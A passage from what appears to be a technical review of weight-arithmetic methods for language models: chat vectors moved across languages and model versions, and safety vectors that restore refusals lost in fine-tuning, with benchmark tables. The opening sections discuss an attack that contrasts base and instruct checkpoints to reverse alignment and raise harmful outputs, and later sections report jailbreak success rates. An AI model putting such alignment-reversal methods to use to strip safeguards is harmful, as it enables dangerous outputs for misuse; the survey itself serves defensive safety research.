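The averages also combine harmful responses to harmless requests with harmful responses to harmful ones. In the separate results for Llama 2, the rate of harmful responses rose by about 18 percentage points on harmless requests and about 14 on harmful requests. A nasty reply to an ordinary question is unpleasant, but it does little to help someone who wants to do something dangerous. The judges scored whether a response was harmful, not whether it was correct or detailed enough to use.

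### Does better alignment make the pair more dangerous?

Zhou and colleagues conclude more broadly that "stronger alignment leads to greater potential for harm". The logic is that a safer instruct model differs more from its base on harmful requests, so the log-ratio is larger and gives attackers a stronger signal to reverse. If this is right, a developer who improves the safety training of an open model also makes this attack more effective, as long as the base is public.

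Zhou and colleagues' main evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which they trained a series of models from the same starting point, on the same set of human preferences, with increasing amounts of safety optimisation. Over most of the range, the safer the aligned model was, the more harmful its reversed version became, and the reversed version was even more harmful than a model trained directly to be harmful. At the strongest level of alignment, however, the reversed model did much worse than the directly trained one and tended to give short responses with little content. They suspect that working token by token is too crude when the two models differ so much.

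That exception matters because developers who care about safety are presumably aiming for the strong end of the range. The four public families don't clearly show the pattern either. Llama 2's instruct model was the safest of the four when prompted and Mistral's was the least safe, yet access to the instruct model added 9 points for Llama 2 and 10 for Mistral. The families differ in many other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it gives the claim little support outside the controlled experiment. Alignment training seems to leave information in the pair that an attacker can use, but the amount doesn't seem to simply grow with the quality of the training.

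The base and instruct models also don't have to come from the same release. Llama 1 and Llama 2 share a vocabulary, so Zhou and colleagues could combine the Llama 2 base with the instruct model from the Llama 1 family. The harmful rate was 41.3 percent, compared with 42.2 percent using Llama 2's own instruct model at the same setting. Withholding the base checkpoint may therefore not prevent the attack if another base model with the same vocabulary is available.

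All the models in these tests date from 2023, and there seems to be no published replication on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer pairs could behave differently in either direction. Many recent base models have already seen assistant-style data before post-training, which should make the log-ratio smaller, but heavier post-training should make it larger. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and errors from a token-by-token approximation can build up more over a long response. CoDIT comes closest to a current test. It shows that the contrast between a Qwen3 or Gemma 3 model and its base still yields coherent, useful text when the sign is positive. The basic mechanism therefore still works, but the rates of harmful responses reported in 2024 may not hold for newer models.

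## Moving assistant behaviour to another model by adding the chat vector

Adding the weight difference to a different model can turn that model into an assistant without any further training. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for developers who build models in languages other than English. They usually take an open base model trained mostly on English and continue its pre-training on text in their own language. To turn it into an assistant, they would then need instruction data and human preference ratings in that language, which are expensive to collect. Meta had already trained the chat version of Llama 2 on such data, mostly in English, and the weight difference between the chat and base versions contains the result of that training.

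Helpfulness transfers well in most tests between closely related models, but there is much less evidence on whether refusals do. Huang and colleagues found that adding the chat vector made models give far fewer unsafe replies to plain requests in Chinese, though role-play prompts still often led to unsafe replies. The later studies below measure capability, and a few measure toxicity or truthfulness, but they don't measure refusals directly.

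### The method

The first step is to continue pre-training the base checkpoint on the new language, which gives the weights $\theta_{\text{CP}}$. The second is to subtract the original base from its chat version. The third is to add the result to the new model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{CP}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Writing $\theta_{\text{CP}}$ as the base plus its own changes gives

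$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{CP}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The new model is therefore the base plus two task vectors, one for the language and one for chat behaviour. As with other task arithmetic, this works only if the two changes don't interfere much. The calculation does not adapt the chat behaviour to the new language.

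### Results for Traditional Chinese

Huang and colleagues continued pre-training Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, from sources such as news, Wikipedia and government reports. They then compared adding the chat vector to this model with fine-tuning it on about 80,000 Chinese requests and answers written by GPT-4. They also put Llama 2's chat checkpoint through the same Chinese pre-training and fine-tuning.

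To measure helpfulness, they translated the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark into Chinese. GPT-4 scored each answer out of ten, with GPT-4's own answers counting as ten. To measure safety, they used Safety Prompts, a Chinese test set, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The plain prompts cover seven categories, such as crime, insults and privacy, with 200 prompts in each. The role-play test has 1,000 prompts.

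| Training of the model | Vicuna score | Unsafe replies, plain prompts (%) | Replies in Chinese, plain prompts (%) | Unsafe replies, role play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pre-training, then fine-tuning | 6.13 | 21.4 | 99.9 | 46.6 |
| Chinese pre-training, then chat vector | 7.03 | 6.1 | 62.6 | 23.0 |
| Chinese pre-training, fine-tuning, then chat vector | 7.37 | 3.4 | 100 | 32.1 |
| Chat checkpoint, then Chinese pre-training and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 7.9 | 99.9 | 31.3 |

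(The figures for unsafe replies to plain prompts are averages over the seven categories.)

Adding the chat vector alone gave a helpfulness score of 7.03, against 6.13 for fine-tuning. GPT-4 did the scoring and also wrote the fine-tuning data, so any resulting bias should favour the fine-tuned model. The order of the steps also mattered. The last two rows use the same Chinese data, but the model that received the chat vector at the end scored 7.37, against 6.46 for the model that started as a chat model. Continued training probably overwrote some of the second model's chat behaviour, and adding the vector afterwards avoids this.

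The vector didn't always beat fine-tuning. On Chinese-LLaMA 13B, a model that other developers had adapted to Chinese, the vector gave a score of 7.07 and fine-tuning gave 7.58. Using both gave 7.86, so the vector improved even a model that had already learned to follow instructions in Chinese. But in Korean, a Llama 2 model with the vector scored 6.08, while a fine-tuned one scored 4.15.

### Do the refusals work in the new language?

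Huang and colleagues first measured toxicity by having the models continue about 2,200 unfinished Chinese passages and scoring the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. The share of toxic outputs was 8 percent after Chinese pre-training alone, 4 percent when fine-tuning was added, and 1 percent when the chat vector was added instead of fine-tuning. The paper prints these values as 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01 under a percent sign, but 0.01 percent of 2,200 outputs would be less than one output, so they must be fractions. This test measures whether a model continues unpleasant text unpleasantly, which is a different skill from refusing a request.

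Safety Prompts is closer to a test of refusals. The chat vector model gave unsafe replies to 6.1 percent of the plain prompts, compared with 21.4 percent for the fine-tuned model. The improvement was largest for insults (13.5 percent compared with 66.0) and crime (8.0 percent compared with 37.5). The chat vector model did no better on physical harm, mental health or ethics, where the fine-tuned model already gave few unsafe replies.

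However, more than a third of the chat vector model's replies to these prompts were not in Chinese. Huang and colleagues note that the vector sometimes makes a model answer in English. With the vector, Chinese-LLaMA gave unsafe replies only 0.7 percent of the time, but 21 percent of its replies were in Chinese. Adding half the vector raised the share of Chinese replies to 99.9 percent, but the unsafe rate rose to 16.2 percent and the Vicuna score fell to 4.61. In that model, safe behaviour seems to have been linked to answering in English.

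The third row of the table is the best evidence that refusals can work in Chinese. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model cut unsafe replies from 21.4 to 3.4 percent, and every reply was still in Chinese. Chinese-LLaMA with both fine-tuning and half the vector gave 0.4 percent unsafe replies and also always answered in Chinese. Transferred refusals can therefore work in the new language, at least for plain requests, but the model may first need some training in answering in that language.

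The same two Traditional Chinese models gave unsafe replies to 46.6 percent of role-play attacks without the vector and 32.1 percent with it. Huang and colleagues report no results for the benchmark's five other kinds of attack. They also didn't run Llama 2's original chat checkpoint on either safety test, so it is unclear how much of its resistance to attack was lost in the transfer. The weak result under role play could reflect a poor transfer or a chat checkpoint that was already weak in Chinese.

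### Later tests in other languages

In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) tested the chat vector on newer models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in seven languages including Amharic, Burmese and Telugu. They added 10,000 new tokens to the vocabulary because the original tokenisers split text in these languages into very small pieces. The results varied a lot between models. On school-level mathematics in Bengali, the Qwen model with the chat vector solved 60 percent of problems, up from 23 percent for the original chat model, while the Llama model with the chat vector solved 31 percent, up from 30 percent.

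Their safety results were also mixed. Averaged over the seven languages, models with the chat vector did better than the original chat models on two tests of hateful language. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the Llama version scored 11 points lower. The hateful language tests compare the probabilities a model gives to harmless and harmful sentences. A model could do well on all three tests and still comply with a dangerous request.

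The most recent large test is in Cantonese. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, continued the pre-training of two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens of text related to Hong Kong, then added the matching chat vectors. They compared each merged model with its donor, the official Qwen model that supplied the vector, on HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Donor | Merged model | Relative change |
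|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 67.36 | 69.51 | +3.18% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 76.30 | 74.36 | −2.55% |

The merged 8B model kept what it had learned about Hong Kong and scored 66.7 on cultural questions, compared with 57.9 for the donor. The larger model also improved slightly on culture, but its score on MMLU, an English general knowledge test, fell from 86.7 to 80.7. About 4 percent of its MMLU responses did not end properly.

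The larger model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the router may be sending English tokens to experts that changed during the Cantonese training. The two donors also had different post-training, so the comparison can't show that mixture-of-experts models are generally harder to merge.

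The merge transferred the donor's language habits along with its abilities, as happened with Llama 2's English replies. When given a Cantonese question and told to answer in Cantonese, the merged 8B model still wrote its reasoning in Simplified Chinese, as its donor did. The larger merged model began reasoning in Cantonese but drifted into formal written Chinese. Cheng and colleagues describe the merge as adding "instruction following and alignment", but HKCanto-Eval covers knowledge and language, so it provides no evidence about refusals.

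Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, used a weighted version of the same sum for Chichewa and Māori. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models in each language, then combined the resulting weight changes with Gemma's chat vector. The Chichewa model with four billion weights averaged 50.9 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the official Gemma model of the same size, though some of this gain comes from the language training. They say the method preserves Gemma's safety behaviour, but their benchmarks don't test refusals, and they caution that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee robust safety across languages.

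### Reasoning vectors

The same arithmetic can move a narrower skill. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (Oguchi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) took the difference between a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and s1-32B, a version fine-tuned on worked reasoning, and added this "reasoning vector" to EZO, a Japanese model with the same architecture. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for school students, EZO's correct answers rose from 4 to 10 in Japanese and from 7 to 16 in English. s1-32B got 9 right in Japanese and 14 in English.

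These numbers are probably too high. Oguchi and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, and a model that writes long chains of reasoning has more chances to mention it. They also ran each model only once. Scores improved steadily as they increased the vector from a quarter of its full size to its full size, which suggests that something did transfer, but this is weak evidence about how much. They didn't measure safety, so it is unknown whether adding the vector changed EZO's refusals.

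### Moving the vector to a newer version

Developers often release a new base model a few months after the last one, and anyone who has fine-tuned the old version must then repeat the work. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried adding the old difference to the new base instead. If a developer trains two versions on similar data in a similar way, the two differences should be nearly equal:

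$$\theta^{\text{old}}_{\text{instruct}} - \theta^{\text{old}}_{\text{base}} \approx \theta^{\text{new}}_{\text{instruct}} - \theta^{\text{new}}_{\text{base}}.$$

They tested this in both directions between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, using the models with eight billion weights:

| Model | IFEval (following precise instructions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
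| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 vector | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 vector | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 |

Both base models became good at following instructions. The MATH column is more informative, because Meta's post-training improved mathematics much more for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 3.0. The Llama 3.0 base with the 3.1 vector scores 44.7, while the Llama 3.1 base with the 3.0 vector scores 29.9. Most of this ability came from the vector, whichever base it was added to.

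Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, found much the same at a larger scale. Adding the Llama 3 vector to the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model produced a model with about 95 percent of the official instruct model's average performance. The Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 vectors point in similar directions, which they attribute to shared post-training data. The vector of a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was almost at right angles to both.

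Cao and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores add up the way the weights do. They predicted each merged model's score by adding the old base's gain from post-training to the new base's score. The predictions explained over 99 percent of the variation in actual scores. That figure is high partly because some benchmarks are much easier than others, and it doesn't mean that each prediction was accurate to within 1 percent.

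If refusals transfer as mathematical ability did, adding an old vector to a new base model would give it the old version's refusals, including their weaknesses, and an old base model given a new vector could benefit from newer safety training. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report refusal rates, so this is a guess. A developer who saved money this way would need to repeat the safety tests on the merged model.

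### What makes a transfer fail

The receiving model must have the same layout as the donor, because each number in the chat vector is added to the number in the same position in the receiving model. Cao and colleagues require the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions, and the same tokeniser. In practice, this greatly limits the choice of models. Oguchi and colleagues used their three models because they could find no other matching set.

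The two models need a common ancestor as well as a matching layout. Without a common ancestor, their hidden units are in unrelated orders, so the addition runs without an error but changes the wrong units. The model can then collapse, as it did when Zheng and colleagues extrapolated between models with different bases.

Models with a common ancestor can also drift too far apart. Lin and colleagues tested this with five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B, three from the main stage and two from midtraining. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics data and added the resulting vectors to the others. For the final checkpoint, the GSM8K scores were:

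| Vector added to the final checkpoint | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| From the early main stage | 19.6 |
| From the middle of the main stage | 17.3 |
| From the end of the main stage | 70.3 |
| From the middle of midtraining | 77.1 |
| Its own, by ordinary fine-tuning | 75.5 |

Adding a vector from a nearby checkpoint worked slightly better than fine-tuning the final checkpoint directly, but adding vectors from much earlier checkpoints made the model far worse than leaving it unchanged. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the models are close together in a connected region of low loss.

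Distance between checkpoints can't fully explain the results, because transfer between the same two checkpoints helped in only one direction. The vector from the end of the main stage raised the final checkpoint's score by about 5 points, but the final checkpoint's vector did not improve the score of the model at the end of the main stage (24.0 percent, against 24.4 without it). Lin and colleagues suggest that a base model must already be fairly capable to benefit from a transferred vector. Further fine-tuning repaired even the worst combinations, so a bad merge can still be a reasonable starting point for training.

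It is hard to predict how much drift is too much. In the Cantonese models, the overall size of the weights changed by less than 0.1 percent during continued pre-training, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that the models had changed only lightly. This measure is rough, since individual weights can change a lot while their overall size stays about the same. Overall size changed less in the 30B model than in the 8B model, yet it was the 30B merge whose performance dropped.

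Differences in vocabulary cause another problem. The first and last layers of a language model have a row of weights for each token, so adding new tokens changes the shape of these layers. If two models number their tokens differently, adding the chat vector can also apply one token's weight change to another token. Huang and colleagues had this problem with Breeze, a Chinese model based on Mistral 7B, so they left out the two vocabulary layers and added the chat vector at half strength to the rest. The result scored 7.77 on the Vicuna questions, against 7.34 for Breeze's own instruct version, so the transfer can work despite a vocabulary mismatch. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping Qwen's vocabulary unchanged.

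The special tokens that mark turns in a conversation need particular care. Yamaguchi and colleagues' own method, ElChat, trains the chat checkpoint directly on the new language, blends the result with the original chat checkpoint and copies back the original weights for the special tokens. Without the copying step, the Llama version's score on English GSM8K fell from 58 to 37 percent. ElChat also needs no base checkpoint, so it works for models such as Phi-4, for which Microsoft published no base checkpoint.

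### Across different architectures

When two models have the same layout but their units are in different orders, it may be possible to match the units before adding the vector. Take a layer that multiplies its input by $W_1$, applies a nonlinear function $f$ to each hidden unit separately and multiplies the result by $W_2$. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the hidden units, then

$$(W_2P^{\top})\,f(PW_1x) = W_2\,f(W_1x),$$

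so the layer's output stays the same. Someone who finds the $P$ that best lines up the donor's units with the receiver's can apply it to the task vector too, using $P\,\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2P^{\top}$ in place of the original changes. Researchers call this kind of matching re-basin. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) applies it to task vectors, with the aim of moving fine-tuning to a new model release without retraining or extra data.

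Reordering can't help when the models have different numbers of layers. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* mentions two possible approaches for that case, removing layers from the deeper model or repeating the last block of the shallower one. No one seems to have published a test of whether refusals survive such a transfer. Methods that work with outputs, such as emulated fine-tuning and CoDIT, avoid the layout problem.

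## Isolating a safety vector and restoring refusals in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning an instruct model often weakens its refusals, even when the training data are harmless. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on five ordinary datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming tasks and school mathematics. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2 percent of the questions in CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions the team wrote. After fine-tuning, the average was 33.6 percent with LoRA and 22.2 percent when all the weights were trained. The worst result, 46.4 percent, came from programming data.

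Models that people upload are less uniform. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public models from Hugging Face with the instruct checkpoints of the same families. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average, or 3.1 points lower without Meta's base checkpoint, which was one of the eight. Four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B were slightly safer than the original, but they wrongly refused far more harmless requests. A repair that pushes every fine-tuned model towards refusing would make this over-refusal worse.

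The chat vector is a poor tool for the repair. If $\delta$ is the change from fine-tuning an instruct checkpoint, then adding the chat vector again, multiplied by $\lambda$, gives

$$\theta_{\text{instruct}} + \delta + \lambda\Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1+\lambda)\Delta + \delta.$$

Adding all of $\Delta$ to a fine-tuned model extrapolates past the instruct checkpoint. When Hu and colleagues extrapolated by doubling the difference, they ruined Gemma's ability to follow instructions. Most of $\Delta$ is still in the fine-tuned model, so a repair only needs to restore the part that fine-tuning damaged.

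### Building the vector from a degraded copy

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their method RESTA, for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". They take a copy of the instruct checkpoint and fine-tune it on harmful questions paired with helpful answers, until it stops refusing. The copy still writes fluently and follows instructions, so it differs from the original mainly in safety. The safety vector is

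$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{degraded}}.$$

They then add a multiple of this vector to the model that needs repair:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

The justification is a simple assumption about what ordinary fine-tuning does. Suppose that it adds a useful change $\delta_{\text{task}}$ and also moves the model some distance $\lambda$ backwards along the safety vector. The repaired model is then

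$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{instruct}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}},$$

and the damage cancels when $\gamma$ equals $\lambda$. Nobody can observe $\lambda$ directly, so people choose $\gamma$ by experiment. The assumption itself could also fail, because a model that forgets its refusals while learning to program may not change in the same way as one that learns to answer harmful questions. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, make a related criticism, that RESTA's success depends on how representative the harmful training data are.

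Both models in the subtraction come from the instruct checkpoint, so RESTA needs no base checkpoint and also works for models whose developers never published one. This can be easy to miss because several papers use "base model" for the chat model they start from. RESTA does require training a model that complies with harmful requests, and anyone able to do that can already remove the safeguards from the instruct checkpoint.

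The degraded copy may also have picked up habits that have nothing to do with safety, such as the typical length or style of the answers in its training data. These end up in the vector as well. Contrastive weight steering tries to remove them by training two copies towards opposite traits and subtracting one from the other:

$$\delta_{\text{contrast}} = (\theta_{+} - \theta_{\text{instruct}}) - (\theta_{-} - \theta_{\text{instruct}}) = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}.$$

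For safety, one copy would learn to refuse harmful requests and the other to answer them. Whatever both copies learn from the shared subject matter and format should largely cancel, but how well it does depends on how closely the two datasets match. If the refusals are all short and the harmful answers are all long, the vector will still include a change in response length.

### How well the basic method works

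Bhardwaj and colleagues used one safety vector for all five models trained with full fine-tuning, and another for the five LoRA models. For full fine-tuning they report:

| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers before repair (%) | After (%) | Task score before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions | 28.9 | 7.1 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Hindi instructions | 8.0 | 1.3 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| English instructions | 34.0 | 9.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
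| Programming | 27.0 | 3.9 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Mathematics | 12.9 | 1.8 | 31.4 | 31.8 |

The repair removed most of the unsafe answers and barely reduced task performance. It was less complete for the LoRA models, where the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 33.6 to 13.2 percent, still six times the original chat model's rate. DARE, a technique that randomly drops some of the fine-tuning changes and enlarges the rest, lowered the average slightly further, to 12.2 percent.

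These CatQA results somewhat overstate how well the vector works, because the harmful questions used to build it also came from CatQA. But its effect isn't limited to those questions. On HarmfulQA, which covers different topics, the average rate of unsafe answers from fully fine-tuned models fell from 10.6 to 1.5 percent, the same as the original model. The vector worked less well in other languages. On a Chinese translation of CatQA, unsafe answers from the LoRA models fell from 55.1 to 37.8 percent, compared with 15.3 percent for the original model.

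In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) reverse the sign of the same difference and call the result a harm vector. They set all but its largest entries to zero, to disturb the rest of the model less, and then subtract it from the weights. They also add a vector to the activations while the model runs, to push it towards safe answers, so only part of their method edits the weights.

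They tested each part separately, and on Llama 2 Chat the trimming turned out to be essential. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 19.8 percent for the original model and 21.7 percent after subtracting the whole harm vector, so the plain method didn't help at all. Subtracting the trimmed vector gave 12.9 percent, and adding the activation step gave 6.2 percent. For models fine-tuned on mathematics or code, even the untrimmed vector helped:

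| Model | Attack success, original (%) | Trimmed vector only (%) | Full method (%) | Task accuracy, original (%) | Task accuracy, full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 79.6 | 51.4 | 37.7 | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| LlamaMath | 56.7 | 20.0 | 15.6 | 25.6 | 24.7 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2 | 62.1 | 51.5 | 29 | 27 |

Task scores held up, but the coding model still answered half of the harmful requests. The method also reduced refusals of harmless XSTest questions, from 17.8 to 8.7 percent for Llama 2 Chat and from 6.1 to 2.6 percent for WizardMath.

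Rates of unsafe answers are hard to compare across papers. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a Llama 2 checkpoint answered unsafely on 1.5 percent of questions sampled from the same source as AdvBench, while Hazra and colleagues reported 19.8 percent for the same checkpoint. Both teams used GPT-4 as the judge, but their prompts to the model or the judge probably differed, so the change in the rate within each study is more informative than the rate itself.

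### Averaging with the instruct checkpoint

An even simpler repair needs no harmful data or degraded copy. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) take a weighted average of the instruct checkpoint and its fine-tuned version, which keeps only a fraction $\lambda$ of the change from fine-tuning. This helps if, as $\lambda$ shrinks, the model regains its refusals faster than it loses the new skill. Peng and colleagues' "safety basin" gives some reason to expect this, because blends close to a chat model were as safe as the chat model itself.

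Farn and colleagues tested weight averaging on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, each fine-tuned on reasoning, medical dialogue, code and the use of software tools. Averaging often brought the attack success rate close to that of the instruct model while keeping the gain on the task, and sometimes it raised the task score further. It also restored most of Llama 3's lost ability to follow precise instructions, which a pure safety vector would not be expected to do. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to restrain training, helped much less.

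Farn and colleagues tested averaging only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and chose $\lambda$ separately for each model using validation data. Averaging also works only if the fine-tuning started from a model that refused. If a developer fine-tuned a base checkpoint, averaging with that checkpoint restores no refusals. But when the starting model did refuse, averaging takes so little effort that a safety vector should have to outperform it to justify the extra work.

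### Filtering out what isn't safety

The safety vector from a degraded copy can still damage other abilities. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage from a weight change in the opposite direction, produced by training only for safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a jailbreak dataset to make it more robust. Its refusals on AdvBench rose from 87 to 98 percent, but its IFEval score for following instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0, and its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 68.3 to 20.0.

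LSSF tries to separate the two with linear algebra. It runs harmful requests with refusals through the instruct model and records what each weight matrix outputs. Singular value decomposition of these outputs gives the directions in which they vary most. LSSF puts the strongest of these directions into the columns of a matrix $U$ and keeps only the part of the safety vector that writes along them:

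$$\delta_{\text{filtered}} = UU^{\top}\delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

An entropy-based rule sets how many directions to keep in each matrix, and the stronger ones get extra weight. When Zhou and colleagues filtered the weight change from jailbreak training this way and added it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, refusals again reached 98 percent, but IFEval stayed at 81.9 and BBH at 68.5. This is good evidence that most of the damage could be separated from the safety gain, at least for this model.

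They then used LSSF to repair models fine-tuned with LoRA to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic. The training data appear to have included some harmful examples, which would explain why fine-tuning left so few refusals.

| Model | Measure | Before repair (%) | RESTA (%) | LSSF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Topic accuracy | 63 | 25 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals on AdvBench | 4 | 33 | 100 |
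| Qwen2.5 7B | Topic accuracy | 68 | 63 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusals on AdvBench | 20 | 94 | 100 |

RESTA worked tolerably on Qwen but failed badly on Llama, which lost most of its topic accuracy and still answered two thirds of the harmful requests. The main experiments didn't include harmless questions that look dangerous, so a model with a refusal rate of 100 percent could also be refusing some of those.

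The explanation for LSSF's success is also less certain than the result. Zhou and colleagues interpret the directions they keep as a "safety subspace", separate from general ability. But they find these directions using only harmful requests, with no harmless ones for comparison, and many of the strongest directions would probably appear for any text. The filter may work partly because it makes the weight change smaller and simpler.

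### Limiting interference with the new skill

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, deal with a related problem, that the safety vector can collide with whatever the fine-tuned model has learned. They change both steps of the method. When they train the degraded copy, they replace the model with its first-order approximation around the instruct weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_{\text{instruct}}) + (\theta - \theta_{\text{instruct}})^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_{\text{instruct}}).$$

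The approximation is linear in the weights, so the effects of separate weight changes add exactly. A vector trained using this approximation should interfere less with other vectors, although the real model it is added to is still nonlinear.

In the second step, they scale the safety vector to suit the model being repaired. They first set its overall size based on the size of the task vector. Then, for each layer, they measure how much the main directions of the two vectors overlap and multiply that layer's part of the safety vector by $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the overlap. This weakens the correction in layers where the overlap is large and the two changes compete.

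EnchTable was tested on models published by other developers, the first three based on Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the reference for safe behaviour, gave unsafe answers 3.0 percent of the time.

| Model | Unsafe, before repair (%) | RESTA (%) | EnchTable (%) | Task score, before repair | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, code | 80.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
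| Llama 3, mathematics | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3, medicine | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5, code | 32.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
| Mistral, general and code | 64.8 | 64.5 | 15.0 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 43.6 |

RESTA matched EnchTable on safety for the two coding models, had no effect on the Mistral model, and made the medical model almost three times as unsafe. So the plain method isn't reliable on models whose training the repairer didn't control. A competing method's developers ran this comparison, but Zhou and colleagues independently found similar failures on Llama 3.1.

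Neither of EnchTable's two changes is enough alone. On the Llama 3 coding model, training with the linear approximation but without scaling left 80.6 percent of answers unsafe, and scaling without the approximation left 63.7 percent. Combining them in a version of the method that edits only the attention layers left 2.9 percent unsafe.

Wu and colleagues also tried ten kinds of jailbreak. After the repair, requests rewritten in slang or as role play got unsafe answers less than 10 percent of the time. Requests that misrepresented their purpose succeeded 25 to 45 percent of the time against the coding and mathematics models, down from over 80 percent. They succeeded about 60 percent of the time against Llama 3 8B Instruct itself.

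Unlike RESTA, EnchTable requires the checkpoint from which the fine-tuning started, because the repairer uses it to calculate the task vector. If a developer fine-tuned a base checkpoint, the repairer needs that base, so releasing the base and instruct checkpoints together can make this repair possible.

### Reusing one repair for many models

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) packages the repair as a LoRA adapter, so that someone who updates a model every few weeks can build it once and attach it each time. The method starts from a model with weakened safety and trains the adapter to make it imitate the original safe model on harmful requests, while a second term in the training objective protects its behaviour on harmless ones. It keeps the adapter only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful text. Attaching the adapter to a new fine-tuned model requires adjusting a single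 number per layer, using a few safety examples for that model.

SafeGene was tested with one adapter for each of five models, reused on four classification and reasoning tasks. On average, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 32.2 to 39.9 percent, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4 percent. Task accuracy was 90.06 percent before the repair and 90.12 percent after. The benefit ranged from 4.4 points for Llama 3 8B to 21.5 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

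In a smaller test on Qwen2.5 7B, Wang and colleagues attached the adapter without adjusting it for the new task. The attack success rate on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, averaged about 36 percent, compared with 34.6 percent after adjustment and 49.6 percent with no repair. Most of the benefit therefore came from a fixed, reusable part that was made without using the new model.

How unsafe these models appear depends heavily on the judge. The main judge, a moderation model trained on BeaverTails, scored about 43 percent of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B's answers as successful attacks. A general language model counted only 80 successful attacks, or 3 percent, in a sample of 2,400 answers from the same models, and 11 after the repair. SafeGene helps by both judges' scores.

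The Safety Direction Adapter of Han and Takahashi is smaller and involves no training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the instruct checkpoint and subtract the average activations to get a direction $v$ of length one, closely related to the refusal direction. The patch to a weight matrix $W$ is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top}W).$$

This edit has rank one and multiplies whatever the matrix already writes along $v$ by $1+\lambda$. Rank-one safety injection (ROSI) also uses this kind of edit to amplify refusals. Because these edits strengthen a signal the model already has, they should in principle work best on models that still tell harmful requests apart from harmless ones.

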